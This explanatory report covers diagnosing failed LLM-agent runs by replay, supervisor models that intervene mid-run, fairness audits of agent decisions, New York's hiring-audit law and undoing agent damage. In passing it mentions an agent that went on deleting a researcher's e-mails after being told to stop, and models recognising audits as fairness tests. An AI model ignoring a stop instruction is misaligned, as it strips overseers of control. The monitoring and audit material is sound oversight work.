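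A diagnosis of a single run is even less reliable than the averages. GPT-6 Luna diagnosed all 62 runs twice and chose the same step in 74 per cent of them. Its two averages were close (+37.1 and +33.5), but the two scores for the same run differed by 21 points on average. An operator who wants to know why a particular run failed should get several diagnoses and test more than one.

To measure how often an agent recovers without any correction, the researchers also chose a step at random in each run and replayed the agent's own action. The agent then succeeded in 27.7 per cent of continuations. Many of the random steps probably came before the mistake, which gave the agent another chance to avoid it. The control reduced this score to −0.6 points, close to the expected zero. The control also changes comparisons between models. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both reached success rates of about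 53 per cent, but DeepSeek V4 Pro more often chose steps from which the agent would have recovered anyway, so its causal repair was +42.3, against +48.4 for Kimi K3.

Five of the failures went unrepaired in every continuation by every model. One action is often not enough to repair a run in which the agent has made several independent mistakes. The models' average repair was 13 points in the 13 runs whose final state contained at least three kinds of error, and 74 points in the 12 runs whose only errors were a missing refund and a missing or incomplete e-mail.

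The last-step shortcut did worse than free choice in this test. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step, and +28.1 when Canale and Soulis made it replace the last action of every run. (They overgeneralise when they describe the 67 to 96 per cent reported by Naagarajan and Streif as a finding about existing benchmarks.) The last step is still sometimes the right answer. In 117 diagnoses, a model that was free to choose any step chose the last one, and 90 per cent of the continuations then succeeded, mostly because the run lacked one final action.

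Scoring the models by agreement would also have ranked them differently. GPT-6 Astra named the step that the other models preferred more often than any other model did, in 87 per cent of runs, but came eighth in repairing the runs. A majority vote among several models therefore cannot replace a test, although the most popular step was usually a better choice than the others.

### Stopping a failure while the run is under way

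A model that diagnoses a finished run starts with the information that the run failed, which nobody has during the run. Judging a run without that information is much harder. Naagarajan and Streif had a judge model classify 660 complete customer-service runs as successes or failures. It labelled 99 per cent as failures, including nearly all of the 64 successes. The probabilities behind its answers separated failures from successes no better than chance.

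Canale and Soulis tested five models as supervisors of runs in progress. They used the same 62 failed runs and added 25 successful ones, and the supervisors did not know which were which. Before each refund, cancellation, e-mail, stock adjustment or declaration that the task was complete, the supervisor received the trace so far and the pending action. It could let the action proceed or replace it, with only one replacement allowed per run. Vendors' reviewer models, by comparison, mostly approve or block actions.

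The software then used replay to measure the replacement's effect, as before. For the net score, the researchers averaged this effect over all 87 runs and deducted five points for every intervention, because interruptions have a downside even when they do no harm.

| Supervisor | Repair after the failure | Repair during the run | False alarms in 25 successful runs | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
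| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | 2 | +29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | not tested | +43.5 | 3 | +27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | 1 | +21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | 8 | +19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | 3 | +18.1 |

All five supervisors intervened in nearly every run that was going to fail, so they differed mainly in whether their interventions helped. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at explaining finished failures but the weakest at preventing them. On the same 62 runs, it scored 14.5 points lower at preventing failures than at explaining them (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 23). The other three models tested on both tasks showed no significant difference between the two scores.

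One possible reason is that Sol often used its one intervention to make the agent read something, such as an order or a policy document. It did so in 81 per cent of the failing runs, compared with 41 to 48 per cent for the other supervisors. Sol also tended to step in early, so it had no intervention left when the agent reached the critical payment or e-mail, and the agent could still make the same mistake. Sol generated about 1,000 tokens before each decision, while the two best supervisors generated about 6,000 and 9,000. Canale and Soulis did not test whether more reasoning would have closed the gap.

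False alarms did almost no damage in this test. When a supervisor replaced an action in a run that was going well, the agent usually finished the task anyway. But 71 per cent of the runs were heading for failure, far more than a shop could accept. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 runs are going to fail, and the supervisors perform as they did in the experiment. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would save about nine of the 20 and interrupt about 118 good runs. Claude Haiku 5.5 would save about seven and interrupt 39. A shop that needs an employee to look into each interruption might well prefer Haiku, despite its lower net score. These false-alarm rates are rough estimates because the test had only 25 successful runs.

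The test has another weakness. Qwen 3.8 Flash produced 18 of the 25 successful runs and none of the failures, so a supervisor could have done well by recognising Qwen's style. The researchers checked this with additional successful runs from the other agents. The supervisors raised fewer false alarms on those than on Qwen's, so they were apparently not relying on style.

### Why the best repair point need not be the cause

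Two corrections would work for the sale refund at the start of this section. The agent could read the missing page of the policy at step 6, or it could pay the right amount at step 33 and report that amount in its e-mail. ReplayRCA would accept both. The correction at step 33 may even score higher, because it does not depend on the agent applying the page correctly. But it does not address the cause of the mistake, so the agent may skip the same page for the next customer.

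Which step is more useful depends on the operator's goal. To rescue a run in progress, the operator needs the last convenient point at which one action still leads to the right result. To prevent further failures, the operator needs to know why the agent skipped the page, and the cause may be outside the run. For example, if the shop's search tool never returns the page on sales, the engineer has to repair the tool. Canale and Soulis acknowledge this difference and recommend combining their scores with labels when researchers want to study causes.

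Establishing a cause takes a stricter experiment. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* proposes running the same agent from the same restored state, changing only the part of its history that the explanation names. For the sale refund, the operator would restore the state before step 21, add the missing page to the text the agent receives and change nothing else. If the agent usually works out the right amount with the page and usually gets it wrong without it, the missing page was a cause of the error.

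### Restoring the state of a real system

ReplayRCA is a preprint about one simulated office. All the agents in it ran small models, and 41 of the 62 failures came from one of them. The ranking of the models could easily change in another setting. To carry over, the method needs only a program that can tell success from failure and a state that the operator can restore.

Exact restoration is easy in OpsWorld because its entire state is data that the software controls. A shop's agent also uses payment services, mailboxes and suppliers' databases, which the shop cannot reset to an earlier state. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), a study of agents in the test environment AppWorld, examines how randomness and hidden state affect replay, and which reconstructed situations are good enough for later analysis. Hidden state includes anything that influences a tool's response but does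 not appear in the trace, such as a counter that blocks the fourth request in a minute.

An operator can partly recreate the conditions of the original run by saving a copy of the shop's database before each irreversible action and connecting the replay to dummy payment and e-mail services. For outside services, the software can return the results recorded in the trace, but only as long as the agent makes the same calls. If the changed action leads the agent to look up another order, the trace may contain no result for that call, and an invented result would invalidate the test.

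Operators can therefore sensibly start by replaying the original action several times, even if they have no correction to propose. If the agent fails again nearly every time, the operator has a stable failure on which to test corrections. If it mostly succeeds, either the restored state differs from the original or the failure was largely due to chance. When Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from the stronger agent, which ran Qwen 3.8 Flash, only three failures from 210 attempts at late-delivery tasks recurred often enough to enter the replay test. In that test, the agent succeeded in 60 to 80 per cent of continuations without any correction.

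## Testing whether an agent's decisions are unfair

Replay can show which step led to a wrong refund, but a single run rarely shows that a decision was unfair. In the earlier example of two equally late returns, the agent refused the customer whose message was full of mistakes. Her trace contains the policy, her message and a refusal that the policy permits. To find out whether her English mattered, the operator needs to submit her request again, both as she wrote it and in good English, and compare the decisions.

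### The same claim, two answers

Resubmitting a request can reveal unfairness that has nothing to do with groups. Suppose the agent approves a certain claim in 70 per cent of runs, and two customers make that claim on the same day. The chance that it approves the first and refuses the second is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, and the chance of the reverse is the same. In general, if $p$ is the share of runs that end in approval,

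$$P(\text{different answers}) = 2p(1-p) = 2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$$

The probability that two runs on the same claim give different decisions rises as the agent's outcome consistency falls. It is nearly 10 per cent when the agent approves the claim in 95 per cent of runs, and it peaks at 50 per cent when the agent approves the claim in half of them.

An operator can measure how often an agent decides identical claims differently by submitting a sample of past claims ten times each in a test system. Using the majority decision from five runs would reduce this inconsistency somewhat. If the agent approves a claim in 70 per cent of single runs, the majority vote would approve it 84 per cent of the time. Two customers with that claim would then get different decisions 27 per cent of the time, down from 42 per cent. If the claim deserves refusal, however, the majority vote makes the wrong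 decision more common.

### What a ratio of 0.75 shows

Suppose the agent approves 60 per cent of claims from one group of customers and 45 per cent from another. The ratio of the two rates is $0.45/0.60 = 0.75$. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline used by American employment regulators, it is a warning sign if any group's selection rate is less than 0.80 of the highest group's rate. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language models. The rule concerns hiring and similar decisions, but a shop can use it as a rough check.

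The ratio does not account for the number of cases, so when there are few it can easily fall below 0.80 by chance. If each group made 20 claims and the agent approved 12 from one and 9 from the other, a gap at least that large would arise by chance 53 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. With 200 claims from each group and the same approval rates, that figure would be less than half a per cent.

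The ratio can also be misleading when approval is very common or very rare. An agent that approves 99 per cent of one group's claims and 96 per cent of another's has a ratio of 0.97, although it refuses the second group four times as often. If it approves 4 per cent and 3 per cent, the ratio is 0.75, although the approval rates differ by only one claim in a hundred.

Even a large and reliable gap between two groups' approval rates doesn't show what caused it. Suppose the agent approves 70 per cent of claims with a receipt and 30 per cent of claims without one, regardless of who makes them. If three-quarters of the first group's claims include a receipt but only three-eighths of the second group's do, the groups' overall approval rates will be 60 and 45 per cent. The agent could even slightly favour the second group, approving 72 per cent of its claims with a receipt and 32 per cent of those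 without, and the group's overall rate would still be only 47 per cent. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* that this effect, known as Simpson's paradox, can make overall and subgroup results point in opposite directions.

The receipt requirement may explain the gap without justifying it. Whether the gap is justified depends on why the shop asks for a receipt, as with the photo required for damage claims.

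### Matched cases and the noise floor

An auditor can compare cases that are identical except for one detail. In a similar experiment reported in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications under names that signalled different races. With an agent, the auditor can submit the same case under several names, whereas an employer would notice the duplicates.

The flip rate is the share of matched cases in which the decision changes with the name:

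$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[A_{s,g}\neq A_{s,h}\right]$$

Here $A_{s,g}$ is the decision on case $s$ under a name from group $g$, $A_{s,h}$ is the decision on the same case under a name from group $h$, and the bracket equals 1 if the two decisions differ. If the agent also gives scores, the auditor can average the difference between the two scores.

Neither figure means much unless the operator also reruns each case unchanged, as in the test of a stated reason. An agent that approves each case in 70 per cent of runs would reach different decisions in 42 per cent of pairs even if the names had no effect. The difference between runs with the same name is the noise floor, and only a difference above it can be attributed to the name.

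Which group benefits from each flip also matters. If the decision flips in 10 per cent of pairs and each group benefits in half of those pairs, the agent's decisions are arbitrary but don't disadvantage either group.

### Why six names differ more than two runs

Morla and colleagues made an error with the noise floor that other auditors could easily repeat. They scored each case under six names, then divided the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the average difference between two runs of an identical case. In an early draft they reported a ratio of about 2.4 and interpreted it as substantial disparity.

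Nearly all of it was arithmetic. Two dice differ by 1.9 on average, but the highest and lowest of six dice differ by 4.1, although all the dice are fair. For noise that follows a normal distribution, the corresponding factor is

$$\frac{E[\text{spread of six scores}]}{E[\text{difference of two scores}]} = \frac{2.534}{1.128} \approx 2.25$$

Random variation produces a larger gap between the highest and lowest scores when more groups are compared. The expected gap is 1.5 times as large for three groups as for two, and 2.7 times as large for ten. Auditors therefore have to compare the spread over six names with the spread that six runs under one name would produce. Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same job applicant scores that differed by 11.6 points out of 100 between the highest and lowest of the six names, while the model's ordinary noise would produce a gap of roughly 11.8 points.

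### What AgentFairBench found

AgentFairBench contains 48 invented profiles of job applicants, borrowers and patients, none with any demographic detail. Each profile appears under names that suggest a white, black or Hispanic man or woman. The model being tested decides whether to advance the applicant, approve the loan or escalate the patient, and gives a score. The results cover 7,909 decisions by Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable models and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B.

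The benchmark used several versions of the prompt to test whether more agent-like behaviour makes disparities worse. In some, the model decided directly. In others, it first reasoned step by step or simulated a discussion between an advocate and a sceptic. In another, it could ask for more information. But each decision was a single model call with no tools run, so a model that asked for more information got none and decided anyway. The benchmark therefore can't detect unfairness that builds up over a run, such as when an agent searches for one borrower's missing payslip but rejects another borrower without looking for theirs.

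The main analysis covered 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt. In most of those with a usable noise floor, the spread across six names was no larger than noise would produce. The spread was reliably larger in two combinations, both using Llama, but the order of the groups was not consistent across profiles in either one.

Scores can follow a consistent order across names even when the spread is small, so the researchers tested for this separately. If names have no effect, any of the six scores for a profile could equally belong to any of the six names. A program shuffled the names within each profile 10,000 times and measured how far apart the group averages were each time. If the real averages are further apart than nearly all the shuffled ones, names probably matter.

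Four of the 34 combinations passed this test after correction for the number of tests. All four were in hiring, and white male names scored lowest in each. The highest and lowest groups differed by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The standard deviation of the group effect was 0.16 to 0.31 times that of the noise from one call to the next.

The direction is less certain than this makes it sound. Two more combinations, both with Haiku, narrowly missed significance. With one prompt, Haiku also put white men last, but with the other it put black men last, by 4.5 points, the largest gap in the study. White men did come last in both halves of the hiring profiles, the original half and the one the researchers added later. But with only five names per group, the design can't separate the effect of a group from that of a few unusual names. Names also suggest wealth and origin. When asked about the Hispanic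 names alone, one model took them to be the names of people born abroad in 70 per cent of answers, and another did so in all of them.

Only one combination had a ratio below four-fifths (0.80). Sonnet advanced 50.0 per cent of applicants with white male names and 64.6 per cent of those with black female names, a ratio of 0.77. These figures are consistent with 24 and 31 approvals out of 48 decisions each, so one more approval for an applicant with a white male name would have raised the ratio above 0.80.

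For any one applicant, random variation between runs affected the decision more than the applicant's name did. That variation averages out over many applicants, but a penalty that always falls on the same group adds up. If an employer's agent advances 50 per cent of one group to interview and 48 per cent of another, the second group loses 200 interviews for every 10,000 applications it submits.

### When the audit changes the answer

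Some earlier audits found that models favour minority applicants, while others found that they penalise them. One suggested explanation was that the result depends on how the question is asked. A 2026 benchmark on charitable aid, FairFund-Bench, found that models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some minorities when ranking requests side by side. If this held generally, an employer could pass or fail an audit depending on which format it chose.

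Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested for unfair decisions in hiring, lending and medical triage with 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took profiles from AgentFairBench and paired each profile with 40 names. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes or no, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed. The researchers planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups, three domains and three response formats. By chance alone, about two of these would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level. After correction for this, none of the 36 was significant.

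There is good evidence against a large effect, but a small one may exist. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than white names on the five-point scale, about half the advantage that the charity benchmark had reported. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.002 to 0.092, which just excludes zero before correction. In the yes-or-no format, white names had an advantage of 0.2 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero.

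In an obvious audit, where all four applications were identical except for names suggesting different races, every model gave all four the same rank. When later asked an open question about the purpose of the request, the models called it a test of fairness or bias in 89 per cent of cases. They also tied every set in which the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and called those fairness tests just as often. The ties may therefore simply be the right ranking for otherwise identical applications, rather than a sign that the models were hiding a preference.

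To get a usable ranking, the researchers disguised the test by combining four applications of different quality and rotating the names, so that over many sets each race appeared equally often at every quality and position. When asked an open question, the models called only 2 per cent of the sets fairness tests. When the question offered "fairness test" as one of several answers, the figure rose to 70 per cent. It was 74 per cent for sets with no demographic difference, so the 70 per cent mostly reflected the wording of the multiple-choice question.

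An application's position in the list affected its ranking about as much as any demographic difference did. The application listed first moved up 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, though the difference could be due to chance. If an employer's agent receives applications in order of arrival, the employer can remove early applicants' advantage by shuffling the list or, better, by having the agent rank it several times in different orders.

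Vohra and Ravikiran also found a mistake in their own experiment. In a test of different wordings, applications with black names seemed to be rated 0.32 points lower. By chance, more of the black names were on weaker applications. Under the original wording, the applications with black names averaged 2.96 points, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When both groups had the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01. Differences in application quality can therefore look like bias even in an audit designed to rule them out, so auditors should check that every subset they analyse is still balanced.

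### Studies that found larger differences

Other studies have found larger differences, some using material closer to real work. In Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, 18 models assessed call-centre employees from 3,000 real transcripts, answering questions such as whether the employee had acknowledged the customer's concern. The researchers changed details that should not matter, including the employee's name, religion, politeness and past scores, and used a model to check that the meaning stayed the same.

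The models' answers flipped in 5.4 to 13.0 per cent of pairs. Information about past performance had the largest effect, up to 16.4 per cent. Past performance doesn't define a protected group, but its effect could easily harm an employee who had one bad month, because one low score makes the next more likely. On average across the models, changing only a name that suggested ethnicity flipped 6.0 per cent of answers. Adding cultural or linguistic markers, such as a few Spanish words, raised this to 9.7 per cent. Instructing the models to be fair helped only modestly.

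These figures are hard to compare with the null results. The flip rate counts changes in both directions and does not subtract a noise floor. A model that gives its usual answer in 97 per cent of runs would flip in about 6 per cent of pairs even with identical transcripts. The extra markers also change more of the text than a name does, so the wording may cause some of the additional flips. The study does establish that an employee's assessment can change for reasons unrelated to how she handled the call.

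Unfairness may also depend on cues that a simplified test leaves out. Vohra and Ravikiran cite research in which models judged people more harshly when dialect hinted at their race than when the text stated it. Morla and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks, who found that instructions against bias removed hiring disparities in simple prompts but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail. Both new benchmarks used short, artificial profiles, so their results are weak evidence about an agent that reads a full application with a cover letter, a photograph and a list of clubs.

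*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (Alexander, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that act for a person in daily life. GPT-5.4 wrote 20 personas for each racial group, gender identity or political leaning and then played them in everyday situations, such as deciding whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. In 506 situations, the choices differed significantly between groups. When the choice was between a formal channel, such as an online portal, and an informal one, such as a text message, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal one 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.4 per cent for white, black and Asian personas.

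The figure of 506 doesn't measure how common such differences are, because the researchers were searching for them. They tested 804 pairings of an activity with a demographic category, and could rewrite a situation up to three times if it showed no difference. With four attempts at the 5 per cent significance level, about 150 of the 804 would show a difference by chance, so most of the 506 are probably real. But the model also wrote the personas' backgrounds and preferences, so the stereotype may already have been in the persona before any choice was made.

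Playing a character is also different from serving a customer. The experiment makes it plausible that an assistant might guess a user's background, assume she can't pay more, and book her a cheaper flight with two stops, but it doesn't test this.

The researchers then asked 500 people which of these differences most needed review. Some people accepted differences that matched their own stereotypes. For example, female personas set off an outdoor siren at the sight of a stranger more often than male ones did. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another found it realistic. Staff who read an agent's transcripts for signs of unfairness may likewise overlook stereotypes they share.

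Together, these studies don't support the claim that current models generally penalise minority names on short, clean applications. They also don't show that agents in operation are fair, because they all submitted test cases to models and none followed an agent's decisions about real applicants or customers.

### Audits of live decisions

An operator can also count how many real cases the agent approved in each group of customers. These counts include the effects of the tools, the policy and the customers' own words. But real cases are not matched, so a gap between groups may come from the mix of cases, as in the example with the receipts. The operator can partly correct for this by comparing claims of the same type, amount and age, but this only covers differences that somebody recorded, and it splits the data into small sets.

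Such an audit needs about 170 decisions from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between 60 and 45 per cent, and about 4,200 from each for a gap between 60 and 57 per cent. Many shops also don't know their customers' ethnicity or religion, and asking them creates a privacy problem.

The cases must also represent the people the agent serves. In a simulation by Biswas and colleagues, 20 auditors each received part of a collection of online comments and measured whether a model flagged comments about one religion as toxic more often than comments about another. The gap between the two rates could range from −1 to 1. When the auditors had similar comments, 90 per cent of their estimates fell within a range of 0.14, but this range grew to 1.81 when the comments differed most between auditors, and many then found a gap in the wrong direction.

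They recommend adding up the auditors' counts instead of averaging their estimates. A retailer with many branches should likewise total the approvals and claims for each group before computing a rate, because otherwise a branch with three claims from one group would count as much as a branch with three thousand. Pooling gives the right overall gap but does not explain the gap. In the receipt example, the pooled gap would still be 15 percentage points even though the agent treats equal claims equally.

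Combining the two methods avoids some of these limits. The operator can copy real claims into a test system and rerun them with only the name or the quality of the English changed. The live count shows whether one group does worse, and the reruns show whether the changed detail contributes to the difference.

### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires some employers to audit such decisions. The city's Public Advocate describes it in *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) as the first law of its kind in the nation. It applies to automated tools that replace or substantially assist an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion, so an agent that ranks applicants may well fall under it, but a refund agent does not. Employers must have a yearly bias audit and publish the ratios for each sex and each racial or ethnic group. The research institute Data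 & Society stresses in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the law is about how tools behave toward actual job seekers.

National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that the law does not require employers to act on a bad result. The law relies on publicity, and the city has done little to make sure that employers publish their results. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a seller of compliance templates, the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the responsible city department had found one.

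These were potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate how many employers in the city comply. The more basic problem is that outsiders often can't tell whether an employer complies, because one who ignores the law looks the same as one who has no screening tool. According to a newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had trouble detecting violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants often don't know that a tool has screened them, so they have no reason to complain.

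Enforcement may become stricter. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* reported that the department had more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus on algorithmic decision-making. The law firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

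Other laws make it riskier to ignore a bad audit. In December 2025, New York State amended its Human Rights Law to allow claims against practices that have a discriminatory effect, even if the discrimination is unintentional. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary if no less discriminatory alternative would work. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Illinois has prohibited AI with a discriminatory effect in employment decisions since January 2026, and also bars employers from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group.

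The federal government has moved the other way. An executive order of April 2025 directed agencies to give such claims low priority, and the employment regulator withdrew its guidance on AI that year. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) notes that federal discrimination law still applies to automated decisions.

### What a sound audit needs

A useful audit starts with cases that the agent could decide either way. In AgentFairBench, Haiku advanced 99.3 per cent of the clearly suitable job applicants and 0.2 per cent of the clearly unsuitable ones, so the applicant's name could hardly change those decisions. It advanced about half of the borderline applicants. In lending, however, it approved 94 per cent of the cases the researchers had considered borderline. An auditor should therefore try the cases on the agent first and choose those with mixed results.

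Each case needs repeated runs to measure the noise, which is how much the decisions vary when the case stays the same. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 matched cases with three runs each, which would reliably detect a group effect half as large as the standard deviation of the noise. With six names, that makes 648 calls if each decision takes one call. This is cheap, since 1,080 calls on Haiku cost them about $2.20. An agent that makes ten calls for every refund costs more to test, but the shop needs to test the whole agent if the whole agent makes the decisions about customers.

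The audit should use several formats, including the one the agent uses in operation. If the agent ranks applicants in batches, a test that rates them one at a time would miss any effect of list position. If the agent makes decisions through tool calls, the audit should test it that way too. In the tests by Vohra and Ravikiran, tool calls gave much the same results as text, but this may not hold for other agents.

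Before trusting a finding of no disparity, the auditor should check that the test can find one. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in their triage rankings and measured how much of each the analysis recovered:

| Size planted | Size measured | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

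The analysis clearly found the two larger disparities. For the smaller ones, the interval included zero, so an auditor who didn't know about them would have reported no disparity. A shop can check its own analysis the same way, by lowering one group's scores by a known amount in a copy of its results. To check the whole test and not only the analysis, it could instruct a trial version of the agent to treat one group slightly worse.

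An audit's detection limit, the smallest effect it would detect four times out of five, is about 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate. In Vohra and Ravikiran's first hiring rankings, the standard error was 0.090 places, so the limit was 0.25. The largest ranking penalty in the charity benchmark was only 0.067 places, far below that limit. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore collected 12,000 more candidate rankings and concluded that any penalty for black names in hiring was below 0.052 places. They did not extend the lending and triage rankings, where the limits stayed at 0.13 and 0.23 places, so a penalty as large as the charity benchmark's could still exist there.

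## Undoing the damage, repairing the agent and restoring its authority

When an operator learns that an agent has made wrong or unfair decisions, it is safer to stop the agent first, then preserve the records, find everyone affected, undo or make up for the harm, repair the cause, test the repair, and return the agent's authority in stages. Restoring a backup too early can destroy the evidence of what happened, and starting with the repair leaves the agent making the same mistake in the meantime.

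In an invented example, a shop rewrites its agent's instructions on 1 October. One careless sentence causes the agent to refuse some refunds for damaged items bought in a sale, although the policy allows them. The shop notices on 22 October, after the agent has decided 4,000 refund requests under the new instructions.

### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

The surest way to stop an agent is to withdraw its permissions in the systems it acts on, for example by revoking its token for the payment service. A message telling the agent to stop is not enough, as the researcher whose agent was deleting her e-mails found. If stopping the agent ends a run after it has made a payment but before it has recorded it, an employee may pay the same customer again. Du and colleagues advise operators to report a cancellation as complete only after the system doing the work has confirmed it.

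The shop can keep the agent running without authority to make decisions, so that it drafts them and employees decide. Each agent needs a named owner, with a deputy for weekends, who can withdraw its permissions at once without consulting the team that built it. Without an owner, the engineers and the complaints department may each wait for the other to act.

Before changing anything else, the shop should copy the traces, the old and new instructions, the agent's memory, its permissions and the current database. If the traces are in the same database as the orders, restoring yesterday's copy will erase today's traces. Engineers need the faulty instructions to replay the wrong decisions. The memory may contain notes such as "sale items are not refundable", which could lead to more wrong refusals even after the shop has corrected the instructions.

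### How many people the wrong rule affected

Complaints are a poor guide to the number of wrong refusals, because many customers accept a refusal without protest. The shop therefore draws 200 of the 4,000 cases at random, and employees decide each one again under the policy. They find 14 errors, or 7 per cent, which suggests about 280 errors in all. The Wilson formula gives a 95 per cent interval for the true rate:

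$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 0.07$, $n = 200$ and $z = 1.96$, the interval runs from about 4 to 11 per cent, or roughly 170 to 460 people if each case concerns a different customer. The interval reflects only the uncertainty from random sampling. If the employees overlooked errors, the true number could be higher.

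The estimate helps the shop decide how many employees to assign and how much money to set aside, but it identifies only 14 of the people affected. The shop still has to find the individual cases and reconsider them, because it can't correct the errors by paying every customer the average loss. If 280 customers each lost 40 dollars, dividing the total among all 4,000 would give each customer 2.80 dollars. Each of the 280 would still be 37.20 dollars short, and the rest would receive money they weren't owed.

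Good records make this search much shorter. *Always-On Agents*, a 2026 survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends linking every outside effect, such as a payment or a message, to the records that justified it. An operator who discovers a bad record can then list the effects that depend on it. Only 27 of the 435 works the survey examined offered any way to roll back a change.

Suppose the shop searches its traces for refusals of sale items under the new instructions and finds 900. Employees review all of them, plus 300 random cases from the other 3,100 to check whether the search was too narrow. If they find no errors in the 300, they can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate among the 3,100 is below about 1 per cent, which still allows for about 30 missed customers. If they find even one error, the shop should work out why the search missed it and widen the search.

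The reviewers should judge each case on the facts available when the agent decided it, then check whether anything has changed since. For example, a customer whose lamp arrived broken may have thrown it away after the agent refused her claim, in which case the shop can't insist that she return it.

### Restoring a snapshot, reversing an action and compensating for it

A snapshot is a copy of a system's whole state at one moment. Restoring it works well if nothing valid has happened since, or if someone has saved the later work separately. If the shop restored its database to 1 October, it would erase the wrong refusals along with three weeks of orders.

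In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this problem on a small scale. An agent edited a text file, and in some tests a colleague edited it afterwards. The researchers then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. They repeated each test with four versions of the file, and its result was the same for all four.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if the file is unchanged | Merge the versions |
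|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed | Agent's edit removed |
| Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | Nothing undone, colleague's work kept | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| Colleague edited the same line | Colleague's work lost | Nothing undone, colleague's work kept | Nothing undone, colleague's work kept |

The files were artificial and the edits never happened at the same moment, so the results don't show how often recovery succeeds in a busy system. They do show that a restoration can succeed technically and still destroy someone's work. In another test, the agent created a database table and a colleague then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state, but also deleted the colleague's row. The recovery would have passed a check that only compared the database with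 the old copy.

Reversing a single action leaves unrelated work alone, but the operator must specify exactly which action to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi used a command that undoes the latest saved change to a set of program files, but a colleague had saved a change after the agent did. The command removed the colleague's change from the current version's history and left the agent's in place. A conditional reversal is safer because it restores the old value only if the record still contains the value the agent wrote. In the shop, such a reversal would reopen a refused request only if no employee had dealt with it since.

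Neither method is enough when later valid work depends on the bad change. Suppose the agent wrongly records a returned coat as fit for sale, and another customer buys it an hour later. Correcting the stock record leaves her with a paid order and no coat, while cancelling her order means she loses her purchase because of the agent's mistake. An employee has to find another solution, such as buying a coat from another supplier.

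Waghmare and Sufi call a change fully restorable only if someone recorded the previous state in full, the agent or person undoing the change can write that state back without outside help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. They classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable. These draft labels may be too optimistic. When one of them rated 148 of the tools with help from an AI system, he judged 67 harder to undo than the draft label indicated and only six easier.

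For everything else the operator needs compensation, a new action that makes up for the old one. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces the idea to database researchers in the 1980s, who called it a saga. They divided a long transaction into small steps and paired each step with a compensating action. To exchange a product, the shop's software might reserve a replacement, charge the price difference and send an e-mail. If the warehouse then finds that the replacement is broken, the software compensates in reverse order by sending a correction, refunding the difference and releasing the reservation.

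*POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that apply this idea to agents. SagaLLM generates the compensating actions when it plans the work, and STRATUS has an undo agent that works from a list of the actions already taken and reverses them. *RAC* objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to choose the compensating action and its details, and the model can get either wrong. A shop with a dozen tools can avoid this risk by having programmers write the compensating actions in advance.

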